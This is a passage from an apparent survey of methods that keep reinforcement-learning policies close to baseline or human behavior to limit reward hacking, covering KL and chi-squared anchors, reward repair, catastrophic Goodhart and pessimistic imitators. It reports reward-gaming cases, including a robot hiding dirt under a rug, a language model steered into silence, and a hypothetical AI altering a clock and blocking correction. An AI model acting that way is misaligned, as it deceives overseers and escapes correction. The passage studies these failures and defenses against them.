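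Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 strengths of the KL penalty on doses, and the best scored −73.4, no better than the baseline's −72.6. With a weak penalty the patient's health suffered badly, and with a strong one there was little or no improvement. A penalty on departures from the baseline's states and actions scored −47.6. This penalty could detect drift from the baseline because unusual glucose levels are rare under the baseline.

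The occupancy anchor worked here partly because the controller could observe glucose. If its inputs had contained only the doses and the time of day, the second network could not have detected unusual glucose levels. An occupancy anchor doesn't require anyone to single out a variable as important, but the state description has to include that variable or something that varies with it. The courier robot's anchor, for example, would miss scuff marks slowly building up in a corridor if the robot's cameras never captured the walls.

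### Where the anchors helped less

The pandemic policy set the level of lockdown. Its proxy reward left out political cost, so without an anchor the policy kept strict restrictions even when few people were infected. Anchors on action probabilities brought it back to about the score of the baseline, the governments' own strategies. That baseline scored −12.26, while a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65. The best anchor of any kind, a KL penalty on the states visited, reached −10.24, about a fifth of the way between them. A policy that has to stay near a poor baseline can't improve much, and the security door example has the same difficulty because the couriers' habits were themselves the problem.

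In the language model environment, the unanchored model wrote nonsense that the small judge scored highly. Adding either a chi-squared or a KL penalty on its answers prevented this in the median run. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, chose the chi-squared model's answers over the baseline's 52.8% of the time and the KL model's 51.5% of the time. All five chi-squared runs fell between 52% and 54%, but one KL run fell to 12%. The gains were small, and the main benefit of the chi-squared penalty was that no run collapsed.

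The "true reward" in this environment was also a learned model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too. The result shows that staying near the baseline keeps a small reward model's scores consistent with a larger one's, but not that it protects something people care about.

### Choosing the strength without seeing the true reward

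The researchers used the true reward to pick the best strength for each anchor, which a designer can't do. The full results show how much the outcome depends on that choice. The next table gives the true reward for the chi-squared anchor on states and actions, with strength as a multiple of the proxy reward's standard deviation under the baseline.

| Strength | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
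|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93 | 9.04 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55 | 9.16 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −48 | 9.17 |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −51 | 8.61 |
| 1 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113 | 7.99 |
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −73 | 5.86 |

In the traffic simulator, results worsened sharply when the anchor was too weak. At a strength of 0.1, the median run did well, but results varied so widely that at least one of the five runs must have failed badly. At 0.05, the typical policy did almost as much harm as one without an anchor. Making the anchor five times stronger than the best value worsened results only slightly, so a cautious designer could choose a strong anchor for traffic and still improve on the baseline.

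The same caution would have failed for glucose control, where the strongest anchor scored well below the baseline. By Theorem 5.1, the best policy for the penalized objective at a strength of 1 does at least as well as the baseline, whatever the proxy's correlation, so an ideal optimizer could not have produced this result. The shortfall must come from the approximations, probably because the estimated divergence is noisy and a large multiplier amplifies the noise.

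A strength of 0.2 beat the baseline in all four environments, although in the pandemic environment the margin was smaller than the usual difference between training runs. This is encouraging, but the pattern was found after the fact and in only four environments. The theory gives a strength of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which equals 0.2 only if the correlation $r$ is about 0.98. For a correlation of 0.8 it gives 0.6, which in the glucose environment lies between a strength that worked well and one that worked very badly.

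Part of the anchoring can also come from where training starts. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments, the policies began as copies of the baseline and still learned to hack the reward when nothing kept them close to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports that its own tomato experiments had to start from a random policy, because a policy that started from the baseline did not hack the reward at all. A good starting point can be enough to prevent reward hacking in a small environment, but the three larger ones show that it isn't enough in general.

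### Training against the worst case

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* repeated these experiments and found that some anchored policies still visited situations the baseline never did. In theory, such a visit should carry an unlimited penalty, but the second network had received too few training updates to recognize it. Training that network more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the network flagged no such visits, which could mean that there were none or that it could not detect them.

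The paper also proposes a different objective, in which the designer assumes a correlation $r$ and the policy maximizes its reward under the worst true reward that has this correlation with the proxy. In the courier example, this means assuming that anything the robot does more often than people did is as harmful as the correlation permits. Policies trained this way did better in the worst case than those trained with the earlier anchors, and about as well on the actual true reward.

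This approach also lets a designer choose $r$ without knowing the true reward. The researchers compared several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score. But each value of $r$ defines its own set of possible rewards, so the worst cases differ. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful when the actual correlation is unknown.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when the researchers tested it on rewards built from the features in the proxy. When they added features absent from training, such as political cost, its advantage shrank, while the version without this assumption lost very little. This single set of experiments shows that a method that relies on a list of what might matter works less well when the missing value isn't on the list.

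### When the baseline breaks a rule someone did state

The human couriers wedge the security door open, so anchoring the robot to their behavior pulls it toward doing the same. If the building manager has forbidden this, the anchor conflicts with the constraint. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021) addresses this situation with SPACE, an algorithm that learns from a baseline that may be bad at the task, violate the stated constraints, or both.

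Each update has three steps. The algorithm first changes the policy slightly to earn more reward. It then moves the result to the nearest policy within a set distance of the baseline, and finally to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint. The permitted distance starts small. It grows whenever the latest policy incurred more cost or earned less reward than the one before, according to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + v\,(J_C - d)^2$$

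where $h$ is the permitted distance, $J_C$ is the policy's expected cost, $d$ is the limit on that cost, and $v$ is a constant.

The distance has to grow because otherwise there may be no policy that satisfies both requirements. The couriers left the door shut on 40 rounds in 100. A robot that always leaves it shut has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.4)$, or about 0.92 nats, from their behavior on that choice alone. With any smaller limit, the robot could not obey the manager's rule.

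Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five tasks. In one, the policy controls traffic lights and may not keep a light red for more than seven seconds at a time. In another, it drives a race car and may brake at most five times. The baseline for the race car came from recordings of a person playing the game and performed poorly, with a reward of only about 5. The researchers compared SPACE with methods that kept a fixed anchor to the baseline, methods whose anchor faded on a schedule, and a method that used the constraint alone.

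SPACE was the only algorithm that satisfied the constraints on every task. On average, it earned 40% more reward than the alternatives and had a tenth of the constraint violations. On the race track, the methods with a fixed anchor moved steadily closer to the poor human driving, which reduced their reward. SPACE moved toward the human driving at first, then away from it as the permitted distance increased. In another task, which rewards moving in a wide circle, SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward with an adjustable distance as with a fixed one.

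These results show that a faulty baseline can speed up learning without determining the final behavior, but not that the baseline's good habits survive. Suppose the robot's permitted distance from the baseline has grown to 2 nats and it uses 0.92 of them to keep the door shut. The remaining 1.08 nats would let it block the fire exit on up to 38% of rounds. No stated cost would rise, so the algorithm would not correct this. Yang and colleagues measured reward and the stated costs but did not test for anything hidden. On their evidence, SPACE is a good way to use demonstrations while enforcing a written rule, but it may protect unwritten values less and less as the permitted distance grows during training.

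### Repairing the reward by comparison with the baseline

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the baseline to find out what is wrong with the proxy reward. They train a policy on the proxy, place its runs beside runs of the baseline, and ask which run in each pair is better. From the answers, a network learns a correction $g$, and training starts again on

$$R_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = R_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

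where $s'$ is the state that follows the action. The cycle repeats, and each new policy is likely to expose whatever error remains.

This requires less foresight than writing a reward. The engineers never thought of the fire exit, but someone who watches the robot park its cart in front of the exit and then watches a human courier use the alcove may well notice the difference.

An answer of this kind doesn't determine how to change the reward. If a person prefers the courier's round to the robot's, the method could lower the reward for what the robot did or raise it for what the courier did. Raising it would be risky, since the courier may have wedged the door open in the same round and would be rewarded for that too. The method therefore favors lowering the reward of the rejected run, and it discourages corrections where the proxy already agreed with the person's choice. When the researchers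 removed these two biases from training, the repaired reward started to favor the baseline's poor actions, and the results became worse and less stable.

The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments. In most of them they deliberately used weaker baselines, so staying close to the baseline was no longer a good strategy. The tomato baseline, for example, had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. Over three training runs per environment, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the baseline in every environment and matched or beat every alternative. One alternative was an occupancy anchor of the kind Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, which had the advantage that the researchers used the true reward to choose its settings.

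The results depended on which runs were compared. Another method compared the optimized policy's runs only with each other. In the tomato environment, that policy headed for the sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. Its runs differed only in how many tomatoes it passed on the way, so the answers never showed that the tomatoes elsewhere mattered. Comparing these runs with a baseline run provided the contrast needed to show this.

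A program answered the questions in these experiments, and no people took part. It chose answers at random, with probabilities that depended on the true reward, so it took account of everything the proxy had left out. A real judge might overlook the same things the engineers did, or might see only part of a run. Each repair in the pandemic environment paired each of 79 runs from one policy with each of 79 from the other, making 6,241 comparisons. Repairs in the traffic and tomato environments needed 361 each.

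Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that a policy that stays the same from one repair to the next does at least as well as the baseline. The proof assumes that every answer is correct and that people judge a run by how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Neither assumption held in the experiments. After the repairs ended, further training on the repaired reward, which is still a proxy, did no harm in the traffic or pandemic simulations but eventually made the glucose policy worse.

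The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the researchers replaced the baseline with a randomly initialized policy, which can't carry human values. In this method, then, the values come from the person who answers the questions, and the baseline gives that person different behavior to look at. The result supports asking people about behavior more than it supports staying close to the baseline.

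### An anchor against a constraint

A direct comparison would hide one variable from two policies, one with an anchor and the other with a list of limits written by people who didn't know what was hidden. In traffic, for instance, the hidden variable might be commute time and the list might cover speed, braking and the distance between cars. The researchers would compare commute times under the two policies. A search found no such experiment. Yang and colleagues combined an anchor with a constraint, but they stated the constraint openly and measured only that.

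A small study shows the effect of adding a constraint once someone has found the problem. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a cleaning robot in a room of 25 squares, four of them dirty. A cheap sensor counts the squares that look clean. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, which is the true goal, or cover it with a rug. When trained on the sensor reading alone, the robot covered dirt twice and carried none to the bin.

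Osei then added a penalty each time the robot covered dirt, and another if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The new policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Penalties alone were not enough; training also relied on demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each batch. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the policy lost most of its gains.

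In this room, the sensor's gain always equals the true reward plus the number of penalized acts. For example, the second policy picked up three pieces of dirt, delivered two and was left holding one. A strict cap on penalized acts would therefore guarantee that the sensor's gain exceeds the true reward by at most the cap. This guarantee is stronger than any anchor's because it holds on every run, not just on average. But it depends on Osei having named both ways to fool the sensor. If the robot could also have tipped its dirt behind a cupboard, the sensor would have counted a clean square and the penalty would have stayed at zero.

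## When the baseline is a learned prediction of people

Any record of the couriers will miss some situations, such as a flooded lobby, so most practical anchors use a model that predicts what people would do. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can predict people very well and still be a poor anchor.

### Close to the model, far from the people

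Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Two towns that are each within 5 kilometers of a third must be within 10 kilometers of each other, but a policy and a group of people can both be very close to a model in KL divergence while the policy is infinitely far from the people.

Suppose no courier ever throws parcels down the stairwell, but the model gives this a probability of 1% per round. The couriers' divergence from the model is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the model fits them very well. A robot that throws parcels on 1 round in 10 has a divergence of only 0.14 nats from the model, but an infinite divergence from the couriers, because couriers never throw parcels.

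Training a predictor minimizes KL(people ‖ model), which heavily penalizes giving a low probability to something people did but hardly penalizes giving small probabilities to things they never do. The anchor uses KL(policy ‖ model), so the optimizer can choose things people never do if the model gives them even a small probability.

A model can also err by being overconfident. The 2022 paper *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* tested baselines whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and varied how widely their actions spread around that average. As the spread shrank toward zero, the KL penalty became extremely large and learning slowed or stopped. An overconfident model therefore blocks harmless improvements, but making it account for uncertainty can allow actions no person would take.

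### A bad habit with a one-time cost

Suppose the robot starts work in a new building, and the predictor has no record of the couriers there. The predictor assigns a 99.9% probability that they are the usual kind, who block the fire exit on 1 round in 100, and a 0.1% probability that they are a kind who always block it. The robot then blocks the exit on every round. The table compares the robot's total divergence from this predictor with its total divergence from one that assigns each round an independent 1% chance of a blocked exit.

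| Rounds, all with the exit blocked | Separate 1% chances | Two kinds of courier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 nats | 4.5 nats |
| 2 | 9.2 nats | 6.8 nats |
| 10 | 46 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 1,000 | 4,605 nats | 6.9 nats |

After two blocked exits, the predictor that allows for two kinds of courier assigns a probability of about 91% to a third blocked exit. From then on, the robot's habit looks normal, and the robot's total divergence never exceeds ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats.

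A long record of couriers keeping the exit clear on their rounds in this building would almost rule out the hypothesis that they always block it. But a record from before any flood could not count against the hypothesis that they keep the exit clear until the lobby first floods and block it from then on, because until the flood this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that they always keep it clear.

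### Little constraint in new situations

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The predictor gives every program that could generate predictions a starting weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the program's length in bits, so simple explanations start with most of the weight. It then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicted the data.

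Their Theorem 1 concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before, such as the first flood. Once it happens, for any target below the highest achievable reward, some policy beats that target while its total KL divergence from the predictor stays below about $\Delta$ bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), where

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d$$

Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for a given task. The three programs compute the written reward $U$, recognize the event, and produce a number $c$ that encodes the target. The constant $d$ covers the code for planning.

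The proof pairs each program in the predictor with a twin that makes the same predictions until the flood, then switches to a plan that earns nearly the highest reward. The twin is at most $\Delta$ bits longer than the original, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times as large. Data from before the flood cannot change this ratio, because both programs predicted it equally well. When the flood comes, the twins hold at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, so the predictor gives any course of action at least that fraction of its probability under the plan. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the plan's probabilities and the predictor's, so it cannot exceed $\Delta$ bits, however long the plan runs.

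With $\Delta$ = 30, the divergence would be at most 20.8 nats, whether the plan lasted a day or ten years. Good planning code would probably need far more than 30 bits, so we can conclude little from the theorem about a very small lifetime limit. The theorem is more relevant to limits that add up over a long lifetime. The policy can also imitate people until the event occurs and keep its whole divergence allowance for afterwards.

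The theorem holds even if no courier has ever done anything like the plan. How bad the plan is depends on the reward. If the surest way to get a perfect speed score is to alter the delivery clock and stop anyone from correcting it, the plan includes both steps. The theorem shows only that a suitable policy exists, but a perfect optimizer with the same allowance would score at least as well as that policy.

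More training data affects the bound only by using up simple events, since an event that has already happened no longer counts as new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that rises without limit. One reason is that dates can serve as events. "Step one trillion" is short to write, and some later step always has a short description. The result does not limit how long such an event may take to arrive, and the next one could lie beyond the robot's working life. The paper's practical evidence is self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

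Some other measures of departure are worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.05, the robot could throw parcels on 5% of rounds even if its baseline were a flawless copy of couriers who never throw them. A finite KL divergence from that copy would at least rule out everything the couriers never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the written reward.

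### The teacher that stopped replying

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested parts of this argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a then nearly state-of-the-art language model that only predicts text. A policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small model called DistilBERT scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the policy received that score as its reward. Unmodified Mixtral was also the baseline for the teacher. Conversations ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

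The researchers had trouble with the usual penalty on each token. Either the policy never started to improve, or it found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered. So they built a network that could not exceed a set limit on total divergence over the whole conversation, and raised this limit during training to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of those four because its policy had learned too little.

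The trained teachers drifted toward saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for more replies. The 20-nat policy used much of its allowance in the first few replies to establish mutual silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so staying quiet added little divergence. The policy also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat policy had too small an allowance to change the spacing, and it only sometimes kept the conversation empty.

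GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs that each side won, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

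The reward covered only the student's mood, so answering the student was an unstated value. The anchor did not preserve it, even though the baseline usually answered the student.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the policy moved further from people than from Mixtral. A policy can stay within 10 nats of a baseline and always do something the baseline does in about 1 in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." This is plausible, but nobody counted such conversations in Mixtral's training data.

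The experiment did not confirm the whole theory. In the theorem, the policy is simple because a short program can search for high reward. Silence is simple for an unrelated reason, and the paper says that step in the theorem remains unverified. The paper also says that both the base model and the training were too weak to validate the theory directly. The experiment does show that an optimizer can push a predictive model into a simple pattern that the model then continues on its own. According to the paper, all leading language models of the time had a KL penalty toward a predictive model, but some later training methods, such as *DAPO* (2025), leave it out.

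### Total divergence and divergence per word

The researchers then doubled the conversation to 512 tokens without changing the total limit on divergence. For the 20-nat policy, this halved the average allowance from 0.078 to 0.039 nats per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so lowering the divergence allowed per token did not make the policies look more normal. The policy had to establish the silence only once, and a longer conversation left more time after the switch.

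The robot in the new building shows the same thing. It blocks the exit in every round, yet its divergence from the predictor with two kinds of courier averages 0.007 nats per round over 1,000 rounds. Even a limit as small as 0.01 nats per round allows 365 nats a year at 100 rounds a day. By the arithmetic of Theorem 1, that is enough for a switch that takes over 500 bits to describe.

Some bad strategies still have a large KL divergence from the baseline over a long run. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a paper on language models that learn from their own majority answers, proves that the divergence grows at least in proportion to length when a strategy keeps departing from the baseline at a fixed share of positions. The table's column of separate 1% chances is an example, since every blocked exit adds another 4.6 nats. Whether the divergence keeps growing like this depends on whether the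 baseline adjusts to what has just happened. Language models do adjust, because continuing the pattern of the preceding text is usually a good prediction. A baseline based only on the current landing would be better at discouraging a lasting bad habit, but it would predict individual couriers less well.

### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

KL anchors would have another weakness even if the model of people were perfect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxy rewards whose errors are occasionally enormous. These errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

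Suppose some ways of scanning a parcel make the courier's timer jump, and human couriers cause a jump of $t$ minutes about once in $t^3$ rounds. A robot that causes this jump in a fraction $10/t$ of its rounds gains ten false minutes per round on average.

| Size of jump (minutes) | Human couriers | Robot | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 nats | 10,000 |
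| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 100 million |

The larger the jump, the less often the robot needs it, and the KL divergence shrinks toward zero while the false gain stays the same. If jumps of $t$ minutes instead had probability $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the same gain would require nearly 10 nats at any of these sizes.

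Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the baseline, then for any target average reward and any KL limit, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If the true reward has a light tail, a small KL divergence can barely change its average, so all the apparent improvement is error. The robot would serve the building about as well as the human couriers do, despite a much higher proxy score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

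Quantilizers have a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, selecting for higher proxy scores eventually brings the average true reward back to the baseline's. Shrinking $q$ selects for higher proxy scores in this way, so a quantilizer with a tiny $q$ would gain almost nothing over imitation.

The outcome is better when errors are independent of the true reward and both have light tails. If the true reward also has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. But errors are rarely independent of the true reward. For example, scores may be exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. With enough noise, the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors.

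The evidence for heavy tails in reward models was weak. In samples from two open models, scores mostly looked close to a bell curve, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would score too highly. Returning their best find 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. A cap on the reward also prevents the failure, but it can hide things that matter. For instance, capping a trading system's reward would remove the incentive to avoid enormous losses.

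Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize large increases in probability more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the proxy reward can rise for a class of distributions, including some with tails so heavy that a limit on KL divergence would not. This result applies only to the proxy, so it does not guarantee any true improvement.

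The researchers tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the reward heavy tails by raising scores to a power of 6, 8 or 10, which keeps their order but exaggerates the extremes, and used a stronger reward model as the judge. With a KL penalty, a higher training reward did not reliably mean a higher score from the judge. Higher-order Rényi penalties made the two rise together more consistently. Because the researchers created the heavy tails on purpose, the result supports the remedy but doesn't show that ordinary reward models need it.

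These measures do not remove the problem with learned baselines. For the robot that always blocks the exit in the new building, the chi-squared divergence from the predictor levels off at 999, which is a much stronger deterrent than 6.9 nats but still a one-time penalty.

### An imitator that asks when unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose a different baseline, which three researchers had introduced earlier. In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, the imitator keeps many models of the person it imitates and weights them by how well they have predicted that person. It takes the leading models seriously, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

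$$\nu_\alpha(a) = \min_{\nu \in \text{leading models}} \nu(a)$$

A model counts as leading if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ admits more models.

Suppose three leading models disagree about what couriers do in a flooded lobby.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry parcels up the stairs | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
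| Wait | 30% | 35% | 20% | 20% |
| Wedge the fire door open | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 80%. With the remaining 20% probability, it asks a courier to choose. An ordinary Bayesian predictor would average the models and leave some probability on the fire door, which an optimizer could then increase.

If the true description of the couriers, $\mu$, is among the leading models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the couriers do. Dividing by a smaller probability makes the KL divergence larger, so for every policy $\pi$

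$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the starting weight of the true description of the couriers, that description stays among the leading models forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. When it does, any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the couriers themselves. The robot can still pick up the couriers' bad habits.

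The main cost is that the system must sometimes stop and ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of its asking probabilities, added up over all time, have a finite expected total of at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $w$ is the starting weight of the true description. Asking must therefore become rare eventually, but the bound can be useless in practice. With two actions, $w$ = 0.01 and $\alpha$ = 0.001, it is nearly 5 trillion, which would allow the system to ask at every step for longer than any courier robot will work.

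Their toy example did far better. An imitator learned to choose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, starting from about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, most of which brought no client request, it asked for help about 487 times on average. Clients would leave if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes, and none left in 20 runs. But the list of models was built to include the agent's actual behavior.

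The guarantee applies only if the list contains an exact description of a real person, which is unlikely. Designers also have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$, and a value small enough to avoid excluding the correct description may lead to more questions. Computing the imitator exactly is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it as an anchor. They suggest a group of separately trained models as a possible approximation, but hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, since all the models might miss the same possibility. They accept that staying this close to people could limit how far a system surpasses them.

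### Partial substitutes

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) develop parts of this idea in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They study a learner that can ask a mentor for help and transfer what it learns between similar states. They prove that its lost reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are irreversible. This suggests that asking for help can be compatible with earning high reward as well as with imitation.

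*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm that combines several existing models, some of which may be unsafe. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average of the probabilities from all the models. After $R$ rejections, it returns no answer. The chance of a harmful output is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models. This bound holds however harm is defined and whichever models are safest.

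In one test, three sources generated images for 30 prompts, and one source hid a credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. With $s$ = 2, the algorithm returned no tampered images. It declined 37% of prompts when it had one try and none when it had four. The two untampered sources were the same image model, so their outputs overlapped far more than those of independent models would. Kalai and colleagues warn that separately trained language models may have very little overlap on long texts, in which case the algorithm would nearly always decline. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task and exclude them from the decision.

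Consensus sampling filters outputs, and neither paper trains an optimizer against the result. The pessimistic baseline therefore has not yet been tested the way the Mixtral experiment tested the ordinary baseline.

Another approach moves the pessimism from the baseline to the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overrating answers. Policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, while those trained on the pessimistic one did better without it. A pessimistic reward model could remove the need for an anchor when the danger comes from errors in a learned reward. It would not help the courier robot, whose speed score is accurate but incomplete.

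## Language-model training with and without a penalty toward the starting model

Language-model developers have run the largest practical test of anchoring a system to its baseline behavior. From 2019, they used a KL penalty to keep models close to the starting model while training them on human judgments. Since 2025, many have trained reasoning models without the penalty.

### Rewarding style and leaving the rest to the penalty

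Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict their choices. They then trained the language model on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

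where $x$ is the passage, $y$ the continuation, $r$ the reward model's score, $\rho$ the starting model and $\pi$ the model in training. Averaged over the continuations that $\pi$ writes, the last term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model.

The penalty encouraged variety and kept the text within the range where the reward model's scores were reliable. The raters judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, which the reward did not measure. When they let the model move further from the starting model, it earned higher scores but wrote less natural text. With the penalty, 5,000 comparisons were enough to produce a model whose text people preferred to the starting model's 86% of the time.

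Later papers give much the same reason for the penalty. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes it as a guard against unnatural or low-quality language that a reward model scores highly, and *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites linguistic coherence.

### The pretrained model and the fine-tuned model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) changed the baseline to a pretrained model that was first fine-tuned to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and penalized distance from that model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of fine-tuned model as a frequent choice of baseline.

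The type of starting model affects what we can infer about human behavior from using it as an anchor. A pretrained model reproduces a broad mix of what people write, including insults and bad advice, while a fine-tuned one also reflects its developers' choices. For the open-weight model in *GLM-5* (2026), for instance, developers filtered role-playing examples for creativity, coherence and consistency, and aimed for a more concise style in general chat. If a policy anchored to such a model stays concise, the anchor has preserved a value that developers explicitly stated at an earlier stage.

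Sometimes the baseline is less directly tied to human behavior. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports a test of a penalty toward a model that had learned to reason from the outputs of another AI system, DeepSeek-R1. That penalty would preserve reasoning habits learned from an AI system, however much those habits owed to human text.

The two kinds of baseline may have a lot in common. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) gave pretrained models a few examples and hints about content. The responses were as similar to those of models trained to be good assistants as the assistants' responses were to each other. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly selects from behavior already present in the pretrained model. None of the comparisons below anchored the same policy to each baseline in turn, which would be necessary to separate people's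 unstated habits from the developers' selection.

### Early doubts

Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimization against a reward model improved summaries, but when the penalty was weak enough, the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence from the starting model, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same as without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked about as well as stopping training early, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

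*ODIN* (2024) studied why language models pad their answers. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, so reward models score them higher and language models learn to pad. A larger KL penalty limited the padding, but it also moved the policy back toward its starting point and lowered its win score against other answers. It worked better to give the reward model separate outputs for length and quality and ignore the length output when training the language model, though this required someone to notice the padding first.

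### Recipes that dropped the penalty

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Developers often train them with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer against a known solution. This removes one reason for the penalty, since there is no learned reward model to exploit. *DAPO* omits the penalty, arguing that a model also has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. *MiMo* (2025), *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025) describe recipes that omit it too. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, also omits the penalty, according to co-author Lambert in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

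| Recipe | Date | Reason for leaving out the penalty |
|---|---|---|
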